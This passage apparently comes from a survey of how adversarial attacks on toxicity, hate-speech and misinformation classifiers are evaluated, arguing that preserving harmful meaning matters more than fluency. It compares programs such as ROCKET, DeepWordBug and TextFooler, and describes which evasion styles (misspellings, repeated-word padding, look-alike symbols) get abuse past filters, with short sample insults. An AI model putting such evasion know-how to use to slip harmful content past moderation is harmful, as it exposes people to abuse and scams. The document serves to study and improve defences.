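The researchers conclude that, among the earlier programs, character edits preserve harmful meaning best. This is clearly true of the reviews, where DeepWordBug, a character-editing program, scored a perfect 2.00 at both settings. On toxic comments it scored 1.45 at the milder setting and 1.03 at the stronger one, barely above the 0.94 of PWWS, a word-substitution program. The task may explain the difference, since a fake review is still fake when misspelt, but a short insult can depend on one word and is lost if nobody can read that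 word.

The scores are also weakened because the researchers don't mention showing raters any unaltered pairs or hiding which program had produced a text. ROCKET's additions are easy to recognize, and ROCKET was the researchers' own method, so a rater who wanted to please them could have scored it generously. That bias would have to be very large, though, to explain the difference between 0.35 and 1.98.

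### From an average score to a success rate

A low validity score doesn't yet say how often an attack gets a harmful message through. For that we need the validity-adjusted success rate. Cen and colleagues' version of the formula needs a verdict on every attempt, but people can't usually read thousands of texts. Researchers can have them read a random sample of the successful attacks instead, and multiply:

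$$\text{validity-adjusted success rate} = \text{ASR} \times v$$

where ASR is the ordinary attack success rate and $v$ is the share of successful attacks that kept the harmful meaning. For example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 attempts fool the classifier, and that raters read 100 of those 600 texts and find 40 of them valid. The estimate is then $0.60 \times 0.40 = 24\%$, or 240 harmful messages that got through. The sample has to come from the successes, because changes that are drastic enough to fool a classifier may also be the ones that destroy the meaning.

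Chen and colleagues published averages and not the share of texts with each score, so we can't calculate $v$ exactly. We can still work out its limits. The 100 toxic comments altered by BERT-Attack averaged 0.35, which makes 35 points in total. A fully preserved text takes 2 points, so there were at most 17 of them. In general, if $m$ is the average and $p_2$ is the share of texts that scored 2, then

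$$\max(0,\; m-1) \;\leq\; p_2 \;\leq\; \frac{m}{2}$$

The upper limit applies if every other text scored 0, and the lower limit applies if as many of the others as possible scored 1. For BERT-Attack, the upper limit is 17.5% (17 whole texts, with a point left over). Its ordinary success rate on HSOL, the collection of hateful and offensive tweets, was 56.8%, so its validity-adjusted rate is at most $0.568 \times 0.175$, or about 10%.

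ROCKET's average of 1.98 means that either 99 texts scored 2 and one scored 0, or 98 scored 2 and two scored 1. Counting only the texts that scored 2 lowers its success rate from 72.4% to about 71%.

The same calculation for all seven entries gives these ranges for HSOL:

| Program | Average score, toxic comments | Fully preserved | Ordinary success rate | Validity-adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
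| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0–17.5% | 56.8% | 0–9.9% |
| SememePSO | 0.69 | 0–34.5% | 66.9% | 0–23.1% |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 0–43.5% | 10.4% | 0–4.5% |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 0–47.0% | 9.9% | 0–4.7% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 1.03 | 3.0–51.5% | 85.4% | 2.6–44.0% |
| DeepWordBug, milder setting | 1.45 | 45.0–72.5% | 56.4% | 25.4–40.9% |
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 98.0–99.0% | 72.4% | 71.0–71.7% |

By the ordinary count, DeepWordBug at its stronger setting is the most successful attack. After the adjustment, it comes well behind ROCKET even at the top of its range. We can't tell which of DeepWordBug's two settings gets more abuse through, because the ranges overlap. We could tell if the paper had reported how many texts scored 0, 1 and 2.

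These figures count only a score of 2 as valid. A more lenient reader might also accept a score of 1, since such a text may still convey some of the abuse. BERT-Attack's adjusted rate would then be between 9.9% and 19.9%. The rate for DeepWordBug's stronger setting would be between 44.0% and 85.4%, so accepting ambiguous texts could nearly double it. Researchers should decide whether to accept these texts before they see the scores.

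### How far to trust these limits

The calculation assumes that the validity scores apply to HSOL, but Chen and colleagues averaged them over HSOL and Jigsaw2018. Jigsaw2018 consists of Wikipedia comments that are on average about four times as long as HSOL's tweets, and changing a few words may do less damage to a long text than to a short one.

The assumption matters more for BERT-Attack than for ROCKET. Suppose half of the rated texts came from each collection. If all of BERT-Attack's Wikipedia comments scored 0, its tweets would need to average 0.70 to produce the pooled score of 0.35. Up to 35% of those tweets could then be fully preserved, and the upper limit on the adjusted success rate would rise from 10% to about 20%. In the worst case for ROCKET, its tweets would average 1.96, and its adjusted rate would still be at least 69.5%.

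There is also sampling error, since another 100 texts would give a somewhat different result. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ texts, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 texts and a share of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. For BERT-Attack's limit of 17.5%, it is about 7 points, so the true limit could be nearly 25%, which would allow an adjusted success rate of about 14%. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where the Wilson interval works better. For 99 valid texts out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 95% to almost 100%.

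The gap between the two attacks remains despite these caveats. But "at most about 10%" is a rough figure, and differences of a few points between programs, such as TextFooler's 4.5% and PWWS's 4.7%, are meaningless.

These results also don't contradict the 81% that Asthana and colleagues found, even though their Hatebase collection comes from the same source as HSOL and they also tested TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Their workers only had to decide whether a comment was toxic, so a text that lost its original abuse could pass because it contained some other rude word. The attacks also differed, because Chen and colleagues gave the programs only the classifier's decision, while most of the programs in Asthana and colleagues' collection had more information and may have needed less drastic changes.

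### Studies that report shares instead of averages

Lv and colleagues tested their program, CT-GAT, on nine of the ten collections that Chen and colleagues had assembled. They replaced the tenth, HSOL, with Founta, another set of abusive tweets, because they had trained CT-GAT on attacks on HSOL's data. Five people rated 40 pairs from Founta and 40 from FAS, a collection of company emails with sensitive information.

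| Result | Founta (abuse) | FAS (sensitive information) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning substantially conveyed (2) | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Meaning partly conveyed (1) | 23.5% | 39.0% |
| Meaning lost (0) | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| Still malicious or sensitive | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary success rate | 99.3% | 86.8% |

The average scores would be nearly the same, 1.53 for Founta and 1.51 for FAS, even though raters found more complete losses of meaning among the abusive tweets and more partial losses among the emails.

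The adjusted success rate depends heavily on the definition of validity. On FAS, it is about 84% if the altered email only has to contain sensitive information, but about 49% if it has to convey substantially what the original did. For Founta, the corresponding figures are 83% and 64%. In at least 4.5% of the Founta ratings, raters judged that a tweet kept some of its original meaning but was no longer malicious, presumably because they recognized the topic but missed the abuse. Raters compared the meaning of the sentence as a whole, so their answers about malicious intent are probably the better guide to whether the harm survived.

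Forty texts are a small sample, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for a result of 50%. The percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 200 ratings but not out of 40 texts, so the researchers apparently counted each rater's answer separately. Calculating the margin as if there were 200 texts would be wrong, because five ratings of the same tweet carry less information than ratings of five different tweets. Lv and colleagues also collected ratings only for their own program, so the results can't show whether it preserves meaning better than its rivals.

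The contest described by Przybyła and colleagues does allow a comparison, because all six teams attacked the same fact-checking classifier, trained to resist such attacks, and the success rates come from the same collection as the rated texts.

| Team | Ordinary success rate | Meaning preserved | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 62% | 62% |
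| SINAI | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 7% | 7% |

Four teams fooled the classifier nearly every time, and three of them rank at the bottom. TextTrojaners, the team behind *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, scored 7%, which stands out less given that two rivals scored only 11% and 14%. MMU_NLP's lead over TurQUaz is within the sampling error. These figures account for the whole meaning of a claim, and about half of the claims in the collection were already true, so they had no harmful meaning to keep.

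Shen and colleagues come closest to rating harmful meaning for a specific purpose. Their raters checked whether an altered comment was still hateful and still attacked the same group of people. This is stricter than asking raters only for a label, but an altered comment could still pass if it turned a threat against the group into an insult.

The sample was 30 comments for each attack and detector. Some of the published percentages, such as 76.0%, can't come from 30 comments but could come from fewer, so they probably cover only the successful attacks. After edits by the four programs that change characters or substitute words, 71.4% to 100% of the comments were still equivalently hateful. When a language model rewrote the whole comment, only 34.8% to 44.4% were. Rewriting had a success rate of 82.4% against Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, but the rate falls to about 29% if only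 rewrites that stayed equivalently hateful are counted.

Raters judged 73.3% to 92.6% of TextFooler's comments still hateful, a much better result than in Chen and colleagues' ratings. These comments were much longer than the HSOL tweets, so they could probably lose more abuse and still be hateful. The raters didn't check whether all of the abuse remained.

Most of the failures came from changes to the words that named the targeted group, so Shen and colleagues ran TextFooler again with those changes ruled out. Its ordinary success rate against Perspective fell from 96.6% to 85.2%, which makes the detector look safer. But the share of comments that were still hateful rose from 73.3% to 95.4%, so the adjusted success rate rose from about 71% to 81%. The size of that increase is uncertain because each share is based on 30 comments or fewer, and the 73.3% alone has a margin of error of about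 16 points.

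## Why is validity judged separately from fluency?

When Shen and colleagues stopped TextFooler from changing the name of the targeted group, they preserved part of the comment's harmful meaning. Most restrictions on attack programs instead preserve things like the number of unchanged words or the smoothness of the prose. This practice comes from image recognition. An early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), applied it to text and asked that practical attacks make changes nobody notices while keeping grammar and meaning intact. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still requires that people can't easily notice the changes. It adds that asking people is inefficient and expensive, so researchers use automatic measures instead.

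Chen and colleagues object that this requirement bundles together things an attacker cares about with things an attacker can often ignore.

### What the attacker needs

Their argument runs as follows.

1. Someone who alters a harmful message wants the filter to pass it and wants readers to understand the harmful part.
2. A change can be large, obvious or ungrammatical and still achieve both.
3. An attacker who can't have everything will therefore give up small changes and good prose before giving up the message.
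4. Researchers who want to imitate attackers should rank their measurements in the same order.

Chen and colleagues support the second step by comparing two versions of a crude tweet about a toaster. PWWS, the word-substitution program, changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic". The other version, in the style of real users, added a space inside one word and some friendly words at the end, and anyone could still read the original sentence. Chen and colleagues also reproduce five altered posts from Chinese social media, which they say people understand easily. We can't tell from five chosen posts how common such alterations are, only that some people use them.

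The resulting ranking pairs each goal with a measure.

| Attacker's goal | How researchers measure it | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | attack success rate | first |
| Keep the harmful meaning | validity, as people judge it | first |
| Use little computation and few tries | number of queries to the classifier | first |
| Change little | edit distance | second |
| Write well | perplexity and grammar errors | second |

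The number of tries matters because a real attacker usually learns only whether a post got through, and may not be able to submit thousands of versions. On one of the news collections, BERT-Attack queried the classifier almost 4,000 times per article on average, against about 300 for ROCKET. Needing more queries makes an attack harder to carry out, but it doesn't affect whether the finished message does any harm.

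Chen and colleagues mean the ranking for cases where the goals conflict. They concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, which weakens the second step for any message that readers have to believe. Readers have to trust a phishing email as well as understand it, but they only have to understand an insult.

Even so, validity matters more than fluency for phishing too. Clumsy writing will probably reduce replies to an email that asks for a password, but without that request, even a fluent email will get no passwords.

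### Would rough text get caught?

The 2019 survey argues that attacks need good grammar because people and grammar-checking software easily spot misspelt words and broken syntax, so an attack containing them would struggle against a real system. Detection by software doesn't need a separate rule, because if a spelling corrector repairs the message before the classifier processes it, the attack fails and the attack success rate goes down.

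Chen and colleagues ran one such defence on altered tweets that had already fooled their classifier. The defence looks for words that are suspiciously rare compared with the words they may have replaced. It flagged 86% of the tweets altered by TextFooler and 90% of those altered by PWWS, but only 30% of those altered by ROCKET and 1.4% of those altered by DeepWordBug at its stronger setting. The defence targets word substitution, so a spelling corrector would probably do better against misspellings. Still, the result suggests that text that looks rougher to people isn't necessarily easier for software to catch.

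### Small changes, few errors and no abuse

The same experiment shows how poorly the second-rank measures track what happens to a message. These are the average changes to the abusive tweets in HSOL:

| Program | Character edits | Added grammar errors | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.8 | 0.03 | +89% |
| PWWS | 18.1 | 0.06 | +249% |
| BERT-Attack | 22.1 | 0.06 | +313% |
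| SememePSO | 13.4 | 0.06 | +217% |
| DeepWordBug, milder setting | 9.1 | −0.01 | +257% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 19.0 | −0.09 | +132% |
| ROCKET | 1,083.4 | 44.99 | −98% |

(The paper prints the perplexity changes as 0.89, −0.98 and so on under a percent sign. It describes them as relative increases, and they make sense only as fractions, so −0.98 means a fall of 98%.)

An attack can score well on edit distance and grammar and still remove the harmful meaning. BERT-Attack changed about 22 characters and added about one grammar error for every 17 tweets, yet raters found most of the abuse gone. They found the abuse almost untouched in ROCKET's output, which scored very badly on both measures.

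ROCKET's figures come mostly from the text it adds, which is largely one harmless word repeated many times. The repeated word accounts for about 1,080 of the 1,083 character edits, so only three or four characters of the tweet itself changed. The errors also seem to be in the added text. ROCKET added 44.99 errors per text on both HSOL and Jigsaw2018, although Jigsaw2018's comments are about four times as long. It used nine times as many repeats on abusive comments as on emails with sensitive information, and it added nine times as many errors. A grammar checker's count of these errors therefore measures the quality of the added text and gives almost no information about the insult.

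DeepWordBug's results show another weakness of the grammar count. The program misspells words, yet the checker found slightly fewer grammar errors in the altered tweets than in the originals. Perhaps the checker can't detect a grammar mistake when it doesn't recognize the words.

### Why repetition lowers perplexity

ROCKET made the tweets ungrammatical and "more fluent" at the same time, if we take perplexity as the measure of fluency. To see how, we need the formula. A language model reads a text as a series of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token $t_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it. Then

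$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

The model is surprised when a word first repeats, but after a dozen copies it expects another, so each further copy gets a probability near 1 and adds almost nothing to the sum. It still adds 1 to $m$. If a message of $n$ tokens has perplexity $A$, and $k$ tokens with perplexity $B$ follow it, the whole text has perplexity

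$$A^{\,n/(n+k)} \cdot B^{\,k/(n+k)}$$

Suppose a 20-token insult has a perplexity of 200 and somebody adds 100 tokens with a perplexity of 1.05 (all figures are invented). The perplexity of the whole text is about 2.5, a fall of almost 99%, even though the insult has not changed. If the insult were gibberish with a perplexity of 2,000, the whole text would still have a perplexity of only 3.7, so by this measure padded gibberish is far more fluent than the original insult.

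Experiments on ordinary prose show the same effect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated their endings. Adding twelve extra copies of the last ten tokens lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.84, and perplexity didn't rise for any passage. One extra copy of only the last token raised perplexity for 70% of the passages, but nine copies raised it for only 0.5%. This fits the mechanism, because the model assigns a high probability to further repeats only after the first few. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) suggests the same explanation for some of its own results, where perplexity did not match how coherent the text was.

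Repetition explains ROCKET's low perplexity much better than exposure to informal writing does. Chen and colleagues suspect that language models were trained on so much informal writing, from Twitter for instance, that ROCKET's texts resemble their training data. If that were the main reason, perplexity should fall wherever ROCKET makes its informal edits. But it rose by 181% and 166% on the two collections of product reviews, where ROCKET added only a few words. On the sensitive emails, which got more padding, it fell by 46% in one collection and rose by 34% in the other. Perplexity fell most, by 98% and 96%, on the abusive comments, which had by far the most repetition.

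A check for varied vocabulary catches the crudest cases. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), researchers who build text generators now report one such check, unigram entropy, alongside perplexity. Unigram entropy is low when a few words make up most of a text, so it would flag ROCKET's padding. But it doesn't test whether a text makes sense. Franca and Tong (2026) show this in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* with a trivial program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens from a collection of web pages in order of frequency. Its output has a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text, and a more varied vocabulary than real web text.

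Perplexity can also be high for good sentences. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made of repetitions had one of the lowest scores, and a well-formed sentence with "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. The paper notes that one unexpected word matters more in a short text. Wang and colleagues likewise found scores unstable below about 25 tokens, and deleting the final punctuation mark raised their average from 169 to 280. HSOL's tweets average 14 words, so perplexity is especially unreliable for them. BERT-Attack's 313% increase probably reflects a few rare words, which would raise the score whether they replaced the insult or something beside it.

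### A survey of how reviews read

Asking people to judge fluency avoids the quirks of perplexity, but fluency and validity are still separate properties. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both in a survey of altered reviews, each at most 50 words long. They recruited about half of the participants through university networks and social media, and the rest through a paid survey site.

Each participant labelled five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals, and said how clear each review was and whether a computer had altered it. Participants then tried to find the changed words in four more altered reviews.

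Participants labelled the altered reviews correctly about 17 percentage points less often than the originals, but naturalness fell much more. They suspected that a computer had tampered with 21.43% of the originals and 60.33% of the altered reviews, an increase of almost 39 points. So people still understood the opinion in many of the altered reviews that they found suspicious.

The results for each program show how loosely the two properties are connected:

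| Program | Suspected of alteration | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| IGA | 59.1% | 87.5% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 86.8% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% |

Reviews that looked natural were not noticeably more likely to keep their labels. If they were, the right-hand column would fall as the left-hand one rises, but the correlation between the two is only about 0.09.

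BAE and IGA are the clearest example. People suspected BAE's reviews less often than IGA's, but labeled them correctly barely more often than guessing would. The 8.5-point difference in suspicion could be chance, since it is based on 233 answers for BAE and 88 for IGA, but the 32-point difference in correct labels is far too large for that. A researcher who compared only how natural the texts looked would have picked BAE, or seen no difference, and missed that nearly half of its reviews no longer had the right label.

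The number of altered words also affects fluency and validity differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that reviews with more changes looked more suspicious and were less clear, but they found no correlation between the number of changes and correct labels. This makes sense for sentiment, because a negative review can stay negative after ten clumsy synonym swaps but become positive after a single antonym swap. Limiting the number of changed words will therefore make texts look better without necessarily making them more valid.

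Readers' command of English affected how often they suspected that a review had been altered, but had little effect on how often they labelled it correctly. Participants with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered reviews, while native speakers suspected 57.0%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may have mixed up the answers to their grammar question, so their result on grammar and suspicion needs more caution. They report that grammar errors didn't make readers more suspicious, and that people saw more errors in texts they took for originals. But the printed question is whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors. On that reading, the result is reversed, and readers suspected 73.0% of the reviews they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct. A mix-up would also explain why participants apparently saw fewer errors as more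 words changed, while an automatic grammar checker found more.

None of the reviews was a harmful message, so the 17-point loss is not an estimate for threats or scams. But the survey does show that readers can find a text unnatural and still understand what its writer meant.

### Is an unnatural message a real threat?

Dyrmishi and colleagues still consider an unnatural text no more of a threat than an invalid one, and Tonni and colleagues share their concern about unnatural text in reviews and phishing.

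Judging validity by fluency seems wrong for abuse, since odd spelling doesn't make an insult less hurtful. The same goes for sensitive information, because someone who receives a leaked salary list wants to read it and will put up with strange formatting.

The argument is much stronger for false news, though the paper's example doesn't support it very well. A program altered a fake news story by replacing the names of a building and a politician with names that don't exist, and Dyrmishi and colleagues call the result unnatural. It is unnatural, but it also no longer harms the politician because the false claim isn't about him anymore, so the text would fail a validity test however natural it looked. A better example would keep the names and the claim but use wording so stilted that no reader believes it.

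Fake reviews and phishing emails depend most on looking natural, but it is an overstatement to say that odd-looking ones pose "no threat". In the survey, about 79% of the original reviews and about 40% of the altered ones escaped suspicion. If the same rates held for emails, a fraudster who altered a message would lose roughly half of the readers who might have trusted it. That is a poor result when targeting one person, but a tolerable one when sending a million emails. The real loss may be smaller, because the participants knew to look for altered text and people checking their email usually aren't looking for it. Some scams may even work better when they are implausible.

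Naturalness should be measured separately, and reported as a rate, wherever the reader has to believe the message. This rate can't replace the validity check. If 30% of the altered phishing emails that fool a filter look natural, we still don't know how many of those contain a phishing request.

### Can the reader make out the words?

Validity does depend on legibility, a weaker requirement than fluency, because a message can't abuse anyone if nobody can decipher it. Programs that replace letters with look-alike symbols can easily make text illegible, and the attack success rate still goes up because the classifier can't recognize the words either.

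Researchers used to guard against this with rules of thumb, such as a limit of one or two changed characters. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) asked people instead. They took common English words of 4 to 14 letters and swapped some of the letters for similar-looking symbols. Workers saw two altered versions of the same word, without the original, and said which was more legible, or whether both were equally legible or neither was legible. In the part of the collection, called LEGIT, that three workers judged, all three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs and at least two agreed on 92.7%.

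The amount of alteration was a poor guide to legibility. Seth and colleagues trained a simple model using only the share of letters changed and how closely the new symbols resembled the old ones. It classified legibility correctly 68% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "legible". A model given a picture of the word reached 87%. Presumably it matters which letters change, and a limit on edits doesn't account for that.

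Seth and colleagues also altered toxic Wikipedia comments and tested a toxicity classifier on them. An earlier attack program had lowered the classifier's performance too, but people could hardly read the text it produced at its heavier settings, so the researchers give those results less weight. Their own alterations lowered the classifier's performance more, even though a model had screened them for legibility.

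LEGIT's word list excludes swear words and slurs, so it doesn't measure how well people recognize abuse. Seth and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because readers in real life have the rest of the sentence to help them. That is probably true for most words, but seeing two altered versions of the same word side by side may have helped their workers, since a letter that was unreadable in one might have been clear in the other.

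A legible word can still be the wrong word. If "man" becomes "ban", a worker who never saw the original will judge "ban" legible. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because of such cases. The message as a whole has to be legible, but not every word does, because readers can still understand a sentence with a missing word if they can guess it from the context.

Asking people to type what they read would expose the "ban" problem. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), a study of pictures with two layers of text, did this with ten participants. At high resolution, they read 99.7% of the words in the outline layer. In small, low-resolution copies, they read none of those words but still read 98.7% of the words in the shading. The images were artificial and unrelated to spam or abuse, but the lesson also applies to look-alike letters. Raters should see a message at about the size its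 recipient would, because a symbol that passes for an "e" on a phone may look quite different on a large monitor.

### Four combinations

Once a message is legible, it can be valid or invalid, and fluent or not. Take "Nobody likes you, so leave the club" as the original:

| | Fluent | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | "No one here is fond of you. Please quit the club." | "Nobdy likes you so leav the club" |
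| **Invalid** | "Everybody likes you, so join the club." | "Nonentity wishes you, so foliage the cudgel." |

A test that screens altered texts for fluency accepts those in the left column and rejects those in the right. It rightly rejects the nonsense about the cudgel, but it also rejects the misspelt insult, which is the sort of thing a real user might post, and accepts a friendly invitation as a successful attack.

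A fluency screen can keep fluent messages that have lost their harmful meaning and discard clumsy ones that have kept it, and these two errors can offset each other in the total. Imagine that 100 altered messages fool a classifier, of which 20 are valid and fluent, 40 valid but clumsy, 30 invalid but fluent, and 10 neither. The screen would leave 50 successes, close to the 60 messages that kept the insult. However, 30 of those 50 are harmless, and the screen has discarded 40 of the 60 harmful ones.

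## How is validity judged for hate speech and toxic comments?

A rater judging an altered insult needs to check whether the text is still abusive, whether it targets the same person or group, and whether the abuse is about as severe as before. An alteration can change one of these without changing the others. For instance, "Bankers are disgusting" is just as rude as the original "Immigrants are disgusting" but insults different people.

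The table applies the three checks to some mild cases. The first two cases come from *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of altered toxic comments.

| Original | Altered text | Still abuse? | Same target? | Same severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sword is an imbecile" | "Sword is an knucklehead" | yes | yes | perhaps weaker |
| "incompetent idiots running Seattle" | "capable geeks running Seattle" | no | yes | no |
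| "Immigrants are disgusting" | "Bankers are disgusting" | yes | no | yes |
| "Immigrants are disgusting" | "Cocktails are disgusting" | no | no | no |
| "Immigrants are disgusting" | "Calling immigrants disgusting is cruel" | no | no | no |

Zhu and colleagues present the change from "imbecile" to "knucklehead" as a good alteration that leaves the meaning unchanged. It keeps the insult and its target, but people call their friends knuckleheads, and "imbecile" is harder to take as a joke. A rater who can only answer "toxic" or "not toxic" cannot record this difference.

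Suppose instead that raters score severity from 0 to 5. Let $A$ be 1 if the altered text is still abusive and $T$ be 1 if it has the same target. The harmful meaning then survives if $H = 1$ in

$$H = A \cdot T \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[s(x) - s(x^*) \leq d\right]$$

where $s$ is the severity score and $d$ is the largest drop that the researcher will accept. With $d = 0$, "knucklehead" probably fails. With $d = 5$, severity doesn't count at all.

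In the last row of the table, somebody condemns the abuse. As in the basketball example, a classifier that correctly labels the text harmless will count as fooled. A cruder classifier that reacts to the word "disgusting" will keep the label "harmful" and look robust.

### One label for hate and offence

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or people for belonging to one. Their list of protected characteristics includes race, religion, sex and disability. "Bankers are disgusting" is abusive but not hateful by this definition, so a study of whether hate speech gets past a filter should count changing "immigrants" to "bankers" as a loss of the hateful meaning.

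A study that puts hate and offence under one label, as Chen and colleagues did, can't detect when an attack turns hateful text into text that is merely offensive. Suppose a program alters 100 hateful tweets, and raters call 40 of the results hateful, 45 merely offensive and 15 harmless. With a merged label, 85% of the tweets are still valid, but with separate labels only 40% are. If the attack fools the classifier in 60% of attempts and these 100 tweets are a sample of the successes, the validity-adjusted success rate is 51% with the merged label and 24% with separate labels.

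Converting graded scores to yes or no can also hide a loss of severity. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets of texts that people scored for hate or toxicity, and treats every score above 0 as hateful or toxic. This lets the paper compare its model with earlier ones, but in a validity test, a threat could fall from the top of the scale to just above 0 and still be labeled hateful or toxic.

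Separate labels for hate and offence don't measure severity. "I will hurt you" is one of HateCheck's non-hateful examples because it doesn't target the reader as a member of a protected group, but it is more alarming than many sentences that count as hate.

### Attack programs go for the insult

Many attack programs begin by finding the words that most influence the classifier's score. Shen and colleagues found that for hate-speech detectors, these are often names of groups or derogatory words such as "inferior". Changing them is an efficient way to flip the label, but it can easily remove the target or the abuse from the text.

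Some researchers use nearly the same procedure to remove abuse on purpose. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognize toxic text, then replaced the words that influenced it most until it labelled the text non-toxic. They aimed to keep each text as close to the original as possible. In the main version of the experiment, a different classifier labelled 83% to 95% of the rewritten texts non-toxic, depending on the collection.

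An attack paper would count every one of those label changes as a successful attack, while Bhan and colleagues count them as successful detoxification. They can't both be right about the same text, and a second classifier can't settle which is right because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that the two procedures are formally close, and warn that somebody could use a detoxification tool to disguise abuse. They also had five people rank the output of four tools by toxicity. These rankings compare the tools but don't show whether any abuse remained.

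### How TaeBench filtered 936,742 altered texts

Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attack recipes on toxic Wikipedia comments and offensive tweets. Twenty of the recipes were variants of one program designed for toxic text, and the other five were more general programs, including TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug. The recipes produced 936,742 texts that fooled at least one of three classifiers the team had trained. The team then cleaned the collection in four steps.

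1. They deleted exact duplicates.
2. A grammar checker removed texts with poor grammar.
3. A classifier fine-tuned on human judgements removed texts that looked unnatural.
4. A toxicity filter removed every text that two models did not both label toxic.

The toxicity filter used two models. Mistral 7B, a small language model given five worked examples in its prompt, labelled 76% of texts correctly. The other model, a classifier fine-tuned on altered texts that people had labelled, reached an F1 score of about 94%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's "toxic" labels that are right) and recall (the share of toxic texts that it finds).

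After each step, people judged a random sample of 200 texts. Three raters judged toxicity, and a fourth settled any disagreement.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| After the grammar check | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| After the naturalness filter | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
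| After the toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The grammar and naturalness filters did not help with toxicity, which fits the earlier evidence that fluency and validity are separate. The naturalness filter removed 32% of the remaining tweets but only 2% of the texts in the larger Wikipedia set. The altered tweets may have been more garbled, or the classifier may have flagged ordinary slang as damage.

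Only the toxicity filter raised the share of toxic texts, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. The share rose 5.6 percentage points over the raw output, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points for samples of 200 texts. The true margin is probably a little wider, because most of the published percentages don't match whole numbers out of 200, so some texts must have been left out of the count.

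Even the raw figure of 88.53% looks high beside *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, which concludes that up to 70% of adversarial texts should be discarded because they don't preserve their original meaning. However, that study's raters compared the meanings of two texts, while TaeBench's raters only had to say whether the altered text was toxic. They used a broad definition of toxicity that covered propaganda and sexually explicit material as well as threats and harassment.

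### What the toxicity filter threw away

The toxicity filter removed 401,782 − 264,672 = 137,110 texts. The human ratios in the table allow an estimate of how many of them were toxic:

$$0.8797 \times 401{,}782 \;-\; 0.9417 \times 264{,}672 \;\approx\; 353{,}400 - 249{,}200 \;=\; 104{,}200$$

So about three-quarters of the texts that the filter removed as non-toxic were actually toxic. Because both ratios come from samples of 200, the estimated number of toxic texts removed has a 95% margin of about 20,000 either way, which puts the toxic share of the removed texts between 61% and 91%. The filter removed about two-thirds of the non-toxic texts, but it also removed 29% of the toxic ones.

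Mistral probably caused most of this loss. The fine-tuned classifier found 92.9% of the toxic texts in its own test, and its recall and F1 score imply a precision of about 95%. If it performed as well on the full collection, using it alone would have discarded about 25,000 toxic texts, and the share of toxic texts among those it kept would have been about the same as in the finished collection. In that case, requiring Mistral's agreement removed nearly 80,000 more toxic texts for little or no gain.

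The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. Its criterion is whether a passage contains "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", which is narrower than the definition the human raters used. A politely worded threat is toxic by the raters' definition but isn't obviously rude.

Both models' scores are also less impressive given how many of the texts are toxic. If 88.5% of the texts are toxic, a program that always answers "toxic" has an accuracy of 88.5% and an F1 score of 94%. If the test texts had roughly that mix, Mistral did worse than this program, and the fine-tuned classifier had better precision but only matched the program's F1 score.

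### Did the filtering make a better classifier?

Zhu and colleagues then added altered texts to the training data of two toxicity classifiers, DistilBERT and detoxify. In the table, a miss is a toxic altered text that the classifier labels harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless altered text that it labels toxic.

| Added training data | DistilBERT misses | DistilBERT false alarms | detoxify misses | detoxify false alarms |
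|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.99% | 56.38% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
| Unfiltered altered texts | 16.55% | 76.31% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| TaeBench | 14.58% | 75.05% | 23.25% | 23.02% |
| TaeBench and harmless altered texts, balanced | 16.29% | 53.02% | 22.92% | 3.97% |

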